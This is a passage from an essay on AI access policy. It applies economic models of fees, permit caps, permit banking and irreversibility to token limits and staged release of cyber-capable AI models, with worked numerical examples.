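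Letting outsiders test the safeguards helps. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government testers to examine its abilities and safeguards. But such testing does not settle individual applications for access. For those, a government could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone the company does not pay.

### Updating the rules

Any set of tiers would soon become outdated. For instance, the 15-million-token task limit would have to fall each time a new model could carry out the attack with fewer tokens.

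How often a regulator revises its rules can change which instrument is best. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a regulator can learn about demand from a fee by seeing how much people buy. It learns nothing from a fixed limit if everyone uses the full amount, unless it can also see the price at which permits trade. If 16 permits trade at $94 when marginal harm is only $84, the regulator knows that it should issue more.

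Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that permits can beat a fee if companies can move them between periods. Suppose demand has risen by $10 in the steep case and everyone expects the regulator to issue enough permits next year to bring the price to $92. Permits will then trade at about $92 today as well. Companies therefore use 18 units this year by borrowing two from next year, and the regulator later issues two extra to replace them. Use is right in both years even though the regulator responds late, whereas a fee would stay wrong until the government changed it.

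This works only if companies expect sensible changes. If they think lobbying will push next year's price down to $60, today's price falls to $60 too, and at high demand use jumps to 50 units, where marginal harm is $220. Pizer and Prest find that a fee can again be better than permits when such political "noise" is large compared with real changes in costs and harm. For climate policy, they estimate that the permits are worth $2 billion more than a fee over five years, though enough noise would reverse the result. AI policy has recently changed quickly and for many reasons, so the noise could be large. Tying each limit to published test results would reduce it.

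Weitzman reaches a less favourable view of saving and borrowing. In his model the regulator sets its rule for two periods and cannot revise it, while companies know their costs in both. If the shocks to demand in the two periods are ε₁ and ε₂, the advantages over a fixed cap in each period, in the notation used here, are

fee: (b − d) × E[ε₁² + ε₂²]/(2b²)

saving and borrowing: (b − d) × E[(ε₂ − ε₁)²]/(4b²)

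where E stands for the average. The second is never larger in size than the first, and both have the same sign. So whenever saving beats fixed caps, a fee does at least as well, and when a fee is worse than fixed caps, saving cannot do better than they do. With independent shocks of $10, saving gains $37.50 under the gentle curve and a fee gains $75. Under the steep curve they lose $150 and $300. These are the same figures as for trade between hospital and power-grid searches, because moving permits between years resembles moving them between uses. If demand shifts by the same amount in both periods, saving gains nothing.

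The two results differ mainly because Pizer and Prest let permits carry over from one set of rules to the next. Weitzman considers it a strong assumption that companies and the government will correctly predict each other. Saved tokens can grow more dangerous as models improve, so saving would be a mistake in the licensed tier, though it could suit a permit market for total use.

### When harm cannot be undone

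Revising a rule cannot undo permanent damage. Some of the economics literature on irreversibility concerns irreversible investment instead. Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), in *The Irrelevance of Irreversibility*, study companies that invest in equipment they cannot resell. Uncertain permit prices make these companies delay investing, which slightly favours a tax. In their simple example, with an interest rate of 5%, a tax beats permits until marginal harm rises 2% faster than marginal cost, rather than until the two rise equally fast. They also show that permits are best when damage grows without bound past a critical level, but that result follows from the shape of the harm, as in Weitzman's original argument.

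When harm would be permanent, a different calculation is needed to decide whether to wait for more information. Suppose giving everyone large budgets on a new model is worth $100 million a month. There is a 10% chance that this allows an attack causing $2 billion of damage in the first month, and a month of testing would show whether it does. Opening access at once has an expected cost of $200 million, while waiting gives up $100 million, so waiting is better by $100 million. If defenders could reverse 95% of the damage, the expected cost would be only $10 million, and opening access immediately would be better, even though the initial danger and the model's value are the same.

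This favours starting with a strict limit and relaxing it as evidence comes in. Anthropic has roughly followed that order. It began with about 40 organisations in April, extended the project to about 150 more, released Fable with safeguards in June, and by November accepted applications for Mythos through expanded programmes. Anthropic could reverse each step because the model stayed on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are published, so a developer would need to test with the largest budgets users might later afford before publishing them.
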